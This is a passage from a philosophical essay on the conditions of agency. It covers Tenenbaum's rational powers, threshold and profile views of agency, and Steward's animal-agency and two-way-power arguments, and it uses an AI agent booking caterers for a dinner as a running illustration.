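Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, gives a reason for adding the power to revise ends. He imagines someone whose only end is singing until she discovers marathon running. On her first training run, her panting spoils her singing, and when she stops to hit a note she is no longer training properly. Pursuing incompatible ends is incoherent, so she must give up or modify at least one. She could sing a lot and be a decent runner, or train hard and sing from time to time. Tenenbaum's theory doesn't tell her which to choose, because it concerns how well people pursue their ends, not which ends they should have. People can settle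 some conflicts by adopting a further end of giving one thing priority. Tenenbaum, for instance, will leave an important football match to look after a distressed child.

He mainly discusses ends that take a long time to achieve and only partly specify what counts as success. Suppose someone is baking a cake and stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of radio won't spoil the cake, and she is enjoying the programme, so at every moment she prefers to keep listening. If she always does what she prefers, she will never finish the cake. Yet there seems to be no last moment at which she has to stop listening, because her end doesn't specify exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready.

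Tenenbaum concludes that she is permitted to stop listening even when she would prefer to go on, and that she must do so often enough to get the cake made, though no rule determines when. She could therefore be rational at every moment of the afternoon without being rational over the afternoon as a whole. Tenenbaum's nonsupervenience thesis is that whether someone is rational at each moment does not determine whether she is rational over the whole period.

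According to decision theory, as Tenenbaum describes it, an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Its defenders will say there must be a best moment to stop listening. Tenenbaum answers with a puzzle by Warren Quinn, which he and Diana Raffman discussed earlier in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks. She receives $100,000 each time she turns it up one setting, and she can never turn it down. She can hardly feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agonizing, and she would gladly return all the money to escape them.

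If decision theory is right, there is a setting beyond which it is irrational for her to go. Suppose another woman's bad back already hurts as much as that setting would, and a company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will increase her pain by one imperceptible step. It would be strange to call her irrational for accepting. Tenenbaum can explain the difference by pointing out that only a long series of increases threatens the goal of living without much pain.

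This is a good argument against expecting a rule to supply the exact moment, but it doesn't prove that no such moment exists. In the cake case, Tenenbaum allows that there may be one he couldn't know about, though a baker who can't find it has to manage without it.

Someone with an afternoon's work to do needs a standing ability to get enough done, even though no particular minute demands it. Tenenbaum calls this the virtue of practical judgment, and in *The Vice of Procrastination* he counts procrastination among the vices opposed to it. People who are short of this virtue can adopt what he calls intermediate policies. A novelist might commit herself to 2,000 words a week, which is easier to follow than "write enough", although a strict policy also leaves less room for her other ends. An AI agent looking for caterers faces a similar problem, since each further search takes only a few seconds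 and might save money. Its designer can limit it to ten quotes so that the dinner gets booked, but then the designer, rather than the agent, has judged when to stop.

Courage is another such virtue. In Tenenbaum's example, two cowards called Sticker and Shifter set out to fetch the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit is in their path. Sticker keeps his end but spends his life taking a few steps forward and running back, so he fails to take the means to it. Shifter decides she doesn't need the trinket and goes home. She breaks no rule, because rationality allows people to abandon their ends, and she could do the same whenever she meets danger. Tenenbaum thinks she still falls short of ideal rationality, because a limitation in her will restricts which ends she can pursue.

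Abandoning a dangerous quest for a cup may be good sense, and from that case alone we couldn't tell Shifter from a prudent person. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she also abandons things she cares about greatly when the danger is slight. The same is true of a machine. An AI agent that drops its goal whenever a web page loads slowly satisfies the norm of means-end coherence but leaves its task unfinished. A complete list should therefore include the power to hold on to an end as well as the power to give one up.

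### Five hard cases

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that work on the ethics of AI should do without thresholds for agency. They doubt that strict definitions of it fit infants, dolphins and bonobos. They also point out that a self-driving car may cope well on a highway but badly in a busy city centre. Pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a driver to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, while those in San Francisco might be alarmed. A car could steer precisely in both cities yet have no information about this difference. Saying only that the car is or isn't an agent leaves out most of what we would want to know about it.

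Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that being an agent makes a categorical difference to how people treat something. For example, owners stop leaving mugs on tables once their cat starts pushing things off them, and people trust other people but only rely on machines. Neither observation requires a sharp line between agents and non-agents. Owners also move mugs off wobbly shelves, and they don't trust cats with many things they would trust to another person, although van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count cats as agents.

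Dung's profile also contains a threshold, because he holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on everything else and isn't an agent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the threshold lies and how informative it is. Of the cases in the table below, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss the cat, and Dung discusses the cat and the chess engine. The other verdicts come from applying their conditions.

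| Case | What seems to be missing | Threshold view (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil) | Profile view (Dung) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | Any end outside the game | Not an agent, if it starts every game afresh | A minimal agent, with a narrow profile |
| Cat | Reflection on its reasons | An agent | High autonomy and efficacy, some planning, little or no intentionality |
| Infant | Long-term planning | An agent once it forms goals from what it has learned | An agent with low planning and intentionality |
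| Weak-willed adult | Reliable execution | An agent | High on all five dimensions |
| Company | A body and perhaps a mind of its own | Probably an agent | Unclear, especially on efficacy |

The verdict on the chess engine depends on what counts as a goal. Supposing that the engine wants to capture the queen helps us predict its moves, and for Dung that is enough for minimal goal-directedness. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can exclude the engine if it starts each game exactly as it started the last, because it then has no individual history from which a goal could develop. This holds even though capturing the queen might look like a new goal, since no programmer chose it for this game. They would have a harder time excluding an engine that kept learning from its opponents.

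A chess engine may look further ahead in chess than a cat can in any activity. On Dung's account, one system literally has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If the engine scores higher on planning and the cat scores higher on autonomy, neither has more agency overall.

Infants pose a problem for a threshold of agency that depends on learning. A newborn has very little history of learning, while a ten-month-old who has learned to drop spoons for fun seems to meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions. They would have to name a day on which the child became an agent or, more sensibly, admit that their threshold is blurred. A profile can instead show how the child's powers grow.

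Dung's efficacy is an odd item in a list of powers because an agent can lack it without being less skilled. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy and so have diminished agency, although they score highly on everything else. In Sosa's terms, they have kept the seat of many competences but lost the bodily shape needed to use them. An AI agent without a payment card is in a slightly similar position, since a card would let it book the caterer but wouldn't make it better at choosing one.

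The weak-willed adult has every power on these lists. She promises a dinner, plans it well and knows exactly why she ought to get up and cook, but she stays in bed. She rightly counts as an agent on both views, since only an agent can be weak-willed. But neither view has a separate category for her failing, which is the kind that Tenenbaum's virtues are meant to prevent. It would be better to set a low threshold for agency and to assess competence with a profile that has a separate entry for execution. If the threshold itself required reliable execution, she would stop being an agent whenever she failed to carry out a plan.

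Philosophers disagree about whether a company's practical powers belong to the company itself or only to its members. Fourie reports that Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the acts of many individuals into decisions of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a group has intentions only in an "as if" sense because it has no conscious mind. Chai and Railton side with French, as does Christian List. They point out that a company can outlive its members, own what none of them owns, and be politically neutral even if all of them have political convictions.

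Under Dung's requirement that an agent act without someone else's mediation, the company scores well on efficacy if its employees are parts of it, and badly if they are other agents it depends on. Adding more powers to the list wouldn't settle which they are. The same question arises for an AI agent that uses several programs and sometimes asks a person for approval.

### Adding powers one at a time

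A developer can add memory, planning and error checking to a language model one at a time. This fits Dung's account, because he thinks that any system with minimal goal-directedness could, in principle, be high on some of the other four dimensions and low on the rest. Chai and Railton's seven capacities are more closely connected. Expectation combines representation with goals, and autonomy is the independent exercise of the other six. Chai and Railton call the seven together a "functional kind", meaning that a system with all of them can coordinate them to pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change.

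Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, raises a deeper doubt about building a mind in stages. An additive theory of human beings first describes perceiving and desiring without mentioning any ability to reflect on reasons, then adds reason as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle prefers a "transformative" view, on which having reason changes what perceiving and desiring are. If this is right, and if it applies to machines, a system that had most of the listed powers but lacked reason might have none of them in the full human sense.

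Boyle raises two problems for additive theories and compares them with classic problems for Descartes' view that mind and body are separate things. The Interaction Problem is to explain how reason can influence the other capacities in the right way if they are independent of it. When the cook learns that the fish has spoiled, for example, she normally stops wanting to serve it. If her desire were merely a push towards serving fish, reason might block it, but it isn't clear why the desire itself should respond to what she has learned. The Unity Problem is to explain why the cook thinks "I am hungry" and not "it is hungry" if reason only oversees an animal that perceives and desires.

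An additive theorist can answer part of the first problem by pointing out that separately built parts may work together very well. In many chess programs, for example, one routine scores positions and another searches through possible moves. Programmers can replace either routine, and the search will still use the scores correctly.

The Unity Problem is harder. Two parts don't become one agent just because one regulates the other and nothing else. Suppose a bank runs a filter that blocks suspicious payments by one particular AI agent. The filter regulates only that agent, yet when it blocks a payment, few people would say that the agent had restrained itself. So an additive theorist can't explain why reason belongs to the cook just by saying that it regulates her desires and nobody else's.

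The transformative view has its own difficulties. The talk *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argued that if nonrational animals do not perceive in precisely the same sense as rational animals, they do not perceive at all, but some of them clearly do. A transformative theorist can deny the conditional claim and say that human and animal perception are two kinds of perception, much as walking and swimming are two kinds of movement. This reply seems fair, but it also makes the view less discouraging for machines, because a system without reason could then have a simpler kind of perception or desire, as a cat does.

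Child development is a further difficulty, because children come to reason gradually and there is no obvious day on which their seeing becomes a different kind of seeing. Chai and Railton's account of evolution also favours building in stages, since they hold that the earliest agents had few capacities and that agents with much higher profiles evolved later. But the order of construction doesn't settle how the finished agent works, because a capacity added last can still change all the others.

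We can test for interdependence without first deciding whether human perception is of a special kind. Once the cook learns about the nut allergy, she starts to notice walnuts in the bread and ignores half her recipes. An AI agent with a separate allergy checker might search as before and have the checker reject one booking after another. A better integrated agent would include "nut-free" in its first search and read the menus differently. An additive theorist can accept all of this, because separate powers can interact to different degrees. The degree of interaction matters more to anyone relying on the system than whether its developers installed the powers one by one.

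### Ten steps in a row

Even separable powers have to work together to complete a task. Suppose that arranging the dinner takes ten steps and that the AI agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are independent of each other and that any uncorrected error ruins the dinner. The chance that everything goes right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that looks excellent at every step therefore fails at about four dinners in ten. If it also catches and repairs four in five of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 1% (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), and the chance of success becomes

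0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The benefit is even greater on longer tasks. Over fifty steps, the agent would succeed about 8% of the time without correction and about 61% with it. Chai and Railton therefore want evaluations of AI agents to measure how uncertainty compounds over many steps. Even high scores for separate powers can't show this by themselves.

Correction also needs judgement. Suppose the agent gets 95% of steps right at first and repairs four in five of its errors, but spoils one in fifty of the steps it got right. Its reliability per step is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.971, and its chance of completing ten steps is about 75%, compared with 90% if it spoiled none.

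Real errors are often not independent either. If the agent misreads the email about the allergy and records that the guest can't eat fish, it will look for the wrong kind of caterer and ask the wrong questions about the menu. Checking the booking against its own notes wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the agent would have to go back to the guest's email.

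## The animal body as a condition of agency

Some philosophers would deny that a system that isn't an animal can act, even if it had every practical power listed above and those powers worked well together. On the animal version of this requirement, only an animal that moves its own body can act at all, so a cat is an agent and a chatbot isn't. On the human-like version, only a human-like animal can have practical reason, the ability to work out what to do and act on the answer, so a cat might be an agent without practical reason. The two versions rest on different arguments, and someone could accept either and reject the other.

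### The spider and the child

Helen Steward, in *Animal Agency* (2022), defends the animal version with an example from Harry Frankfurt. A spider walks across the ground. Then a child ties strings to its legs and makes them move in exactly the same way. The spider moves its legs in the first case, but the child moves them in the second. This seems to be the same contrast as between raising one's arm and having someone else lift it, and we can draw it without knowing whether spiders have beliefs or intentions.

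People also do things without intending to, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch or fiddling with their jewellery, and Steward counts these as actions. In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward (2014) concludes that causation by mental states can't be what makes something an action, because so much action occurs without it. A causal theorist can reply that a typist doesn't need a separate intention for each key, since her intention to write a letter guides her fingers, but this reply doesn't obviously extend to fiddling with jewellery.

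In her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward gives a less demanding account of what we think an agent is:

- It can move at least some parts of something that we regard as its body.
- It has some form of subjectivity, or point of view.
- It has simple mental states such as wanting, perceiving and trying.
- It settles some questions about how its body moves.

An earlier paper, also titled *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2009), argues that there is a right answer about what an agent is, and that philosophers can't just choose a definition. It cites as evidence that children recognise agents before they ascribe beliefs.

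Being alive isn't enough to meet these conditions. A paramecium is a single-celled organism whose swimming direction depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. Steward thinks that if such factors fix all its movements, it belongs with robots and self-driving cars, even though it has a metabolism and they don't. A cow can't decide to give up grazing, but it seems to determine exactly when and where it takes its next step. Steward therefore excludes present-day machines mainly because she thinks they settle nothing, and whether she is right depends on what settling requires.

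### Settling and determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one way for things to go. Steward argues that if it were true, nobody would ever act:

1. An agent acts only if it settles, at the time, whether some movement of its body occurs.
2. An agent can't settle a question that something else has already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled every movement.
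4. So if determinism is true, there are no actions.

She adds that animals obviously do act, and concludes that determinism is false.

Steward supports the first two premises by appealing to how we trace causes. When a thrown brick breaks a window, we trace the damage back to the person who threw it. When an animal moves, we usually stop at the animal. Earlier events may influence it, but she thinks the animal itself has to turn that influence into movement.

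The freedom Steward has in mind is quite small. Suppose the cook cares so much about her guest's allergy that it is inconceivable that she would choose the walnut tart. Steward can accept this, and even that the cook will inevitably make some nut-free dessert that afternoon. Only the occurrence of this particular action has to be open, so it is enough that the cook could have refrained from reaching for the flour just then.

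Antony Eagle, in his *AJP Book Note* on Steward's book, doubts that the ordinary concept of agency includes settling in this strong sense. He accepts that if something else settles the outcome when he acts, it must do so through his action, not by bypassing him. If the state of the world on Monday made it certain that the cook would buy lentils on Friday, it did so through her decision to buy them, whereas someone who pushed her hand towards the packet would bypass that decision.

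Eagle also rejects the inference from "animals act" to "determinism is false". Before Darwin, people thought that animals were well adapted because a designer had made them so. After Darwin, they gave up the designer but went on calling animals well adapted. Eagle expects that if physicists discovered deterministic laws governing every particle in animal bodies, we would likewise go on calling animals agents.

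Steward can cite the evidence about children, which suggests that philosophers did not invent the concept of an agent. The evidence supports a shared early distinction between things that move themselves and things that don't. It gives much less support to premise 2, because a baby who expects a dog to move without a push has no opinion about whether the past made the dog's movement inevitable. Eagle's doubt therefore seems justified.

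### Powers that an agent need not use

Steward also puts her view in terms of two-way powers. On this view, someone with an opportunity to sing can sing or not sing, even if we hold fixed everything that has happened up to that moment. *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (Steward 2020) contrasts such powers with water's power to dissolve copper sulphate, which is one-way because the water can't do anything else once the conditions are right. *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives a similar example, in which iron, oxygen and water come together and inevitably produce rust. On Steward's view, inanimate things can manifest their powers but can't exert them.

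Kim Frost has posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks that two-way powers are a special kind of power. If a single description, such as "acting", covers everything a two-way power does, it is really a one-way power to act. If no single description does, there are really two one-way powers, such as one to sing and another to refrain. Frost thinks that Aristotle's account of rational powers, such as a doctor's medical knowledge, provides a way out. Steward prefers to treat the "two ways" as ways that events can go, not two ways of using the power. A person who has been silent for an hour had the power to sing throughout but didn't exercise it. Steward's account answers the dilemma, but it doesn't show that anything has a two-way power.

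Steward argues that people do have two-way powers. Someone in a chair at noon has the power to stand up at noon and also the power to stay seated. If each of these were a one-way power whose conditions were all present, she would have to do both at once, which is impossible. A determinist can answer that the conditions for both are never all present, because if she wants to stay seated, a condition for standing up is missing.

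Steward would deny two-way powers to a machine that follows its program, because the program, the stored data and the input together fix its next step. She points out that a printer can "eat" paper and a fallen log can "dam" a stream, but doubts that people exercise the same powers when they eat something or dam a stream. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that "chooses" a caterer wouldn't be doing what the cook does when she chooses a menu.

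Language models complicate this a little, because they usually select words partly at random. Most software calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If an engineer restores a saved AI agent with the same seed and the same inputs, it should book the same caterer again. In practice, differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic can change the result. One could also replace the seed with a truly unpredictable source, such as radioactive decay.

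But this wouldn't satisfy Steward. In her 2012 book she said that radium has a two-way power to emit a particle or not, but she has since withdrawn the claim. Radium has a general capacity to emit particles, but nothing about it explains why it emits one at a particular moment, so it has no power to emit one at that moment. A machine whose choices depended on radium's emissions would have an open future without having any more control over it. O'Brien's computer, with its 80% chance of suppressing a desire, raised the same worry.

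An undetermined movement in the cow's brain might also be mere chance, so Steward has to explain why the cow is any better off. She admits that indeterminism among small particles doesn't explain agency. In a good mechanism, each part does what its neighbours make it do. If animals are only mechanisms of this sort, she fears that the parts do everything, leaving nothing for the animal to do. She therefore suggests that a whole animal can affect its own parts by coordinating them in ways that the laws governing the parts don't explain. She calls this top-down causation and says that her account of it is far from final.

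The case against machines depends on this unfinished part of the theory. If neurons simply act on one another as transistors do, then animals settle nothing either, and Steward's conditions exclude them along with machines. If the organisation of a brain does give the whole animal some extra control, the case still requires showing that engineers could never build anything organised that way. We can't compare the cook and the AI agent by experiment, because nobody can restore the cook to the exact state she was in on Friday and see whether she buys lentils again. Steward does establish that if agents must settle things in her sense, ordinary computer programs aren't agents.

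### "She could have done otherwise"

Compatibilists, who think free action is possible even if determinism is true, have several readings of "could have done otherwise". An older one takes "the cook could have made a gratin" to mean that she would have made one if she had chosen to. Another takes it to mean that she has a general ability to make gratins, which she keeps even when something makes it certain that she won't. Christian List places the alternatives at the level of psychology, not physics. An AI agent can do otherwise in the first two senses if it would have booked a different caterer given different instructions, and we can check whether it would have.

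Frost describes a subtler position, which borrows from Aristotle. The *Introduction* (2026) to a collection of papers on two-way powers explains the background. Aristotle noticed that medical knowledge enables a physician either to heal a patient or to harm him. If the presence of the patient were enough to activate this knowledge, the physician would do both at once. So something else must determine which she does, and Aristotle's answer is "desire or choice". A compatibilist can therefore say that physicians have a two-way power, and that desire determines how they use it. (Frost and Ian Campbell now both deny that Aristotle meant this as an account of voluntary action in general, but compatibilists can use the idea whether or not he did.)

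Steward (2013), in *Responses*, asks why desire isn't just another condition for exercising a power, as the presence of salt is for water's power to dissolve it. She imagines a doctor who is sometimes too anxious to work, although he still knows his medicine. If calm is a condition for using his power, then some psychological states are conditions, and a compatibilist has to explain why desire is different. If desire is a condition too, then all the conditions together make the result inevitable, and the power looks one-way.

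Steward suggests that we often ascribe the desire afterwards. We see that somebody has done something, find no sign of accident or compulsion, and conclude that they must have wanted to. This is plausible for someone who gets up and wanders to the window, but less so for the cook, who has wanted to give a dinner since Monday and has told eight people so. Steward can say that such a desire influences the cook without determining what she does, but Steward and the compatibilist disagree about whether influence is ever less than determination.

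She has a better answer to another of Frankfurt's well-known arguments. Suppose Jones kills Smith of his own accord. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching, and would have taken control of Jones's brain and made him do it if he had shown any sign of holding back. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Steward (2022), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, replies that Jones exercised a two-way power, which implies that he could have done otherwise. If Black had intervened, Smith would still have died, but Jones would have been Black's instrument. So Jones could have avoided *killing* Smith, in the sense in which killing is an action. This answers the argument based on Black's presence, but leaves open whether Jones would have had that option in a deterministic world.

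### Reason as part of a way of life

The human-like version has a different source, Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008), which argues that we can't describe what a living thing is doing without some idea of its kind. An amoeba reproduces by dividing, but when a human skin cell divides in much the same way, the person has only grown or healed a little. A chemist who watched the cell divide and knew nothing about the organism couldn't tell whether it was reproducing or healing.

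Boyle's transformative view of reason also starts from the kind of creature the agent is. As Steward explains it in her 2022 paper, Boyle takes Aristotle to mean that "rational" describes a whole form of life. Animal life builds on the life of plants and also transforms it, and rational life does the same to animal life. The claim is about what human beings are like when they develop normally for their kind, so a person who never learns to speak or reason is not a counterexample. On this view, practical reason is the form that wanting and perceiving take in one kind of animal. The cook's hunger, for instance, is already something she can question, by asking whether she ought to wait for her guests before she eats.

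In *The Efficacy of the Good*, O'Connell (2018) makes a more general claim that fits this approach. He argues that to understand how a capacity produces change, we have to know what activity it is for, and that to understand the activity, we have to know what kind of thing has the capacity. If he is right, we can't define practical reason first and then look for things that might have it.

None of this yet excludes machines. That human reason transforms human desire doesn't imply that reason can exist only by transforming an animal's desire. To get that conclusion one would have to argue as follows:

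1. To have practical reason is to want and perceive in a special way.
2. Only animals want and perceive.
3. So only animals have practical reason.

Boyle's view supports the first premise. The second premise restates the animal version, so the human-like version needs Steward's arguments, or others that support the same claim.

Suppose explorers meet intelligent aliens with eight limbs, who make plans and criticise each other's reasons. It would be absurd to deny them practical reason because they aren't *Homo sapiens*. Thompson's approach doesn't require us to, since the aliens have a life form of their own, and what counts as a good reason for them might differ from what does for us. The requirement must therefore be that practical reason belongs to some rational kind of animal. But if rational creatures could differ from us in their needs, senses and upbringing, defenders of the requirement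 need to explain why they would still have to be animals.

A company also makes plans and gives reasons for them, but it has no bodily needs such as hunger. A defender of the requirement can reasonably reply that a company borrows its practical reason from the people who work there, since they take part in most of its decisions. An AI agent doesn't borrow its reason in the same way from the people whose writing it learned from, because none of them is present when it picks a caterer, for example. Whatever makes that choice has to be something in the system.

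The hardest case is an exact physical duplicate of a person. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into such a duplicate of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that it had any thoughts, because its words had no history connecting them with things. Swampman is a problem for Thompson's approach because it has no parents and, arguably, no species. If the lightning had copied the cook instead, her double would read the email about nuts, throw out the walnuts and ring the guest to check. If the human-like version implies that the double does none of this for a reason, most people will count that against it.

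Its defenders could say that the double is human because she is built like a human. But we can imagine surgeons replacing all her neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts that do the same job. A functionalist will say that the double remains an agent throughout. Steward could say that the double stops being an agent if the new parts merely do what their neighbours make them do. That reply assumes a difference between neurons and chips for which there is no agreed evidence.

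The duplicate also shows that something can be both artificial and an animal. If biologists assembled a living cat from chemicals, it would meet the animal version of the condition just as any other cat does. *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes John Searle's 1980 remark that a machine can obviously think, because we are such machines. Searle, a critic of the idea that running a program is enough for thought, also allowed that a man-made machine with a nervous system like ours could think too.

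### Could a machine be wise?

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, also argue from Aristotle, but their argument doesn't rely on the need for a living body. Aristotle distinguished natural virtue, which consists of good habits and feelings, from full virtue, which also requires practical wisdom. A wise person can tell what to do in a new situation, including when to break a rule. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn to behave as well as a "nice teenager" with good habits, but they deny that it could be wise.

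In one of Groff and Symons's examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. He then gets the chance to see a band he has wanted to hear all his life, in a town too far away to return from that night. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, but at least some adults would forgive the man for going. In another example, a hospital has to weigh respect for each patient against fairness to all of them. A machine could learn about respect from one set of examples and fairness from another, but it would then have to determine which applies. A third set could teach it that, and Groff and Symons ask whether it would need further training on when to rely on the third.

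Groff and Symons's main argument is that no rule tells us the wise thing to do in every case, while a trained system can only apply rules or generalise from its examples. Both claims may be true, but the first is about what anyone could write down as a guide to conduct, and the second is about how a mechanism works. A wise person's brain may also work in regular ways, even though she follows no rule when she decides what to do. Groff and Symons would reject this reply because they think practical wisdom is a power that doesn't consist of regular sequences of any kind. Their argument therefore depends, like Steward's, on a controversial account of how human beings work.

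They had in mind systems such as DeepMind's Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot trained to follow 19 rules, which they say could not decide between rules that conflicted. Current language models can discuss at length whether a promise outweighs a concert. This makes the comparison with a table-thumping teenager less apt, though it doesn't prove that the models judge well. In any case, the argument is about virtue. Nice teenagers may lack it, but they are still agents, and some could organise a dinner for eight.

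### Where an action starts

Even someone who doubts these arguments might think that an agent needs a body to get anything done. Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in the 1960s for an action that an agent doesn't perform by doing something else. The cook greets a guest by waving, and waves by moving her arm, but she doesn't normally move her arm by doing anything else. There have to be basic actions, because if she always had to do one thing before she could do another, she could never begin. Davidson thought that all basic actions are movements of the body, taking "movement" broadly enough to include standing still.

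Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, explains why the body is more than equipment that reason uses the way a captain uses a ship. Reasoning about what to believe ends in a belief, which is still part of the reasoning. On Luthra's view, reasoning about what to do ends in an intention, and carrying it out, for example by walking across the room, is a further step. Practical reason therefore has to "reach past itself" and depends on abilities that are not themselves rational, such as putting one foot in front of the other. He also argues that people are entitled to rely on these abilities without first collecting evidence that their legs work.

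A robot has obvious counterparts. It lifts its gripper without doing anything else first, and routines for balance and grip handle the details. The counterparts are less obvious in a program that works through software tools, but the structure is the same. The AI agent arranging the dinner books the caterer by submitting a form, and submits the form by producing a line of text that other software carries out. It doesn't produce that text by doing anything further, so if it acts at all, producing the text is its basic action. Its training has given it the knack of writing such commands correctly, which does roughly what Luthra's physical abilities do for people.

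So the need for basic actions neither excludes programs nor shows that they act. We can use it to locate where the series of things done would begin, but the first item might be something that merely happens, as when a sleeper's arm goes up.

Steward's condition that an agent move its own body is harder for a program to meet, because it is unclear what the program's body would be. The forum comment *extended embodiment* lists candidates for ChatGPT's body: the software, the running software, the processors and memory, the whole data centre, the data centre with its staff, or all of these plus the power and water supply. None is an obvious choice, and an AI agent doesn't move most of them. A robot's body has clearer boundaries, but the model that controls it may run on a distant server and control fifty other robots.

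It isn't obvious that an animal body should matter so much to agency. Steward thinks of agency as a power to move oneself, but some philosophers think of it as a power to affect other things, which an AI agent certainly does when it transfers a deposit. A person whose brain signals went straight to a computer could also pay the caterer without moving a muscle. She has a living body, but the payment seems to be her action because she meant to make it and controlled how it was made.

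A body also makes its owner vulnerable. The cook can burn her hand, and she gets tired and hungry. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that human beings learn to reason for themselves only because others look after them when they are weak, and that philosophers have paid too little attention to this. A robot can also be damaged, and its designers can make it avoid damage, but this doesn't show that damage matters to the robot. A program is even less vulnerable, because its operator can restore it from a copy.

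Yet vulnerability doesn't seem necessary for acting. Homer's gods can't die, but readers easily understand them as agents who scheme and interfere. And when the cook keeps nuts out of the stew, she is thinking of her guest's safety, not her own. A stronger argument would have to show that a goal can't be an agent's own unless the agent has something of its own to lose.

### Acting without consciousness

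"Subjectivity", the second item in Steward's account, can mean consciousness, so that there is something it is like to be the agent. It can also mean only that the agent has information about the world from its own position, such as where the door is in relation to itself. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has subjectivity in this weaker sense. If agency requires the stronger sense, machines can act only if they can be conscious, and nobody knows how to establish whether they can.

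Steward thinks that some of the things people do unconsciously are actions. Research on vision seems to support her. A patient known as DF, who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide, couldn't say or show which way a slot was turned, but when David Milner and Melvyn Goodale asked her to post a card through it, she turned her hand correctly. Some researchers infer that unconscious vision guides the details of our movements, while conscious vision helps us decide what to do. Philosophers call this the zombie action hypothesis, after the imaginary beings that behave just as we do without being conscious.

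In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* (2016), Shepherd argues that the hypothesis is too strong and that conscious visual experience does help control action in some circumstances. He also argues that in human beings the brain processes underlying the experience of trying are not distinct from those underlying trying itself. If so, the experience is not merely a report produced after the trying is over.

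Neither DF's case nor Shepherd's argument settles whether a being without consciousness could act intentionally. DF was conscious and understood what the experimenters had asked her to do. Shepherd's claim about trying concerns human brains. Even if trying and the experience of trying share the same processes in us, some other system might try through processes that produce no experience.

A wholly unconscious double of the cook would, by hypothesis, plan the dinner, change the menu when the vegetarian wrote, and stop if the guests cancelled. Nobody would say that she had cooked by accident, or that somebody else had moved her hands. On a functionalist view, she therefore acts intentionally. An opponent can say that she only seems to have intentions, because nothing is ever good or bad from her point of view. But the double's case doesn't prove this claim about what having an intention involves.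 The opponent has to explain which part of settling on a dinner, and keeping to it, an unconscious being couldn't do.

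## Staying alive and having goals of one's own

One attempt to explain why an agent needs something of its own to lose comes from theoretical biology. A bacterium that can't feed soon falls apart, whereas a chatbot that nobody has used for a year works as well as ever when somebody opens it again. Some biologists and philosophers think that this is why the bacterium has goals and the chatbot doesn't. We can set out their argument like this:

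1. A practical agent has goals of its own.
2. A system's goals are its own only if its continued existence depends on its own activity.
3. Only organisms depend on their own activity in this way.
4. So artificial systems have no goals of their own, and are not practical agents.

This is the mildest version of the organism requirement, since bacteria satisfy it. A living cell that biologists assembled from chemicals would satisfy it too, so "artificial systems" in the conclusion means only those that aren't alive.

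Whether a system has goals of its own depends largely on what "its own" means. A goal might be a person's own because she thought of it, because she loses something if it fails, or because she is the one pursuing it. A nurse who gives a patient his pills is pursuing a goal that a doctor set and that mainly benefits the patient, but the nurse is still the one pursuing it.

### From self-production to goals

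In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the very components on which the network depends, and that marks itself off from its surroundings in doing so. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a single cell:

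- Metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids.
- These fold and assemble into working parts, such as membranes, but only if conditions inside the cell are right.
- The cell keeps conditions right by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane.
- That transport needs the membrane and the proteins that the first two processes supply.

If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A car factory is different, because it makes cars and depends on other factories for its machines.

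Flames and hurricanes also keep going by drawing energy from their surroundings, but nobody thinks they are agents. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's organisational account distinguishes organisms from them by how an organism's constraints depend on one another. A constraint channels a process, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. Moreno and Mossio call this closure, though it doesn't cut the organism off from its surroundings, since it still has to take in food and get rid of waste. A flame keeps itself hot enough to go on burning, but it doesn't build a set of parts that produce one another.

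Moreno and Mossio then derive goals from closure. An organism's activity helps explain why it still exists, because it would have died if it had done nothing. They infer that its goal is to maintain its own organisation, and that the conditions it must meet to survive are norms for its activity. On this account, agency belongs to the constraints that regulate the organism's interactions with its environment. The standard example is a bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail that moves it towards food.

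Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a gap in the original theory. A system might produce itself in a stable environment and yet be unable to respond when conditions got worse. He therefore also requires adaptivity, so that an agent can tell better conditions from worse ones and adjust its behaviour to stay viable (Tomczyk, 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*).

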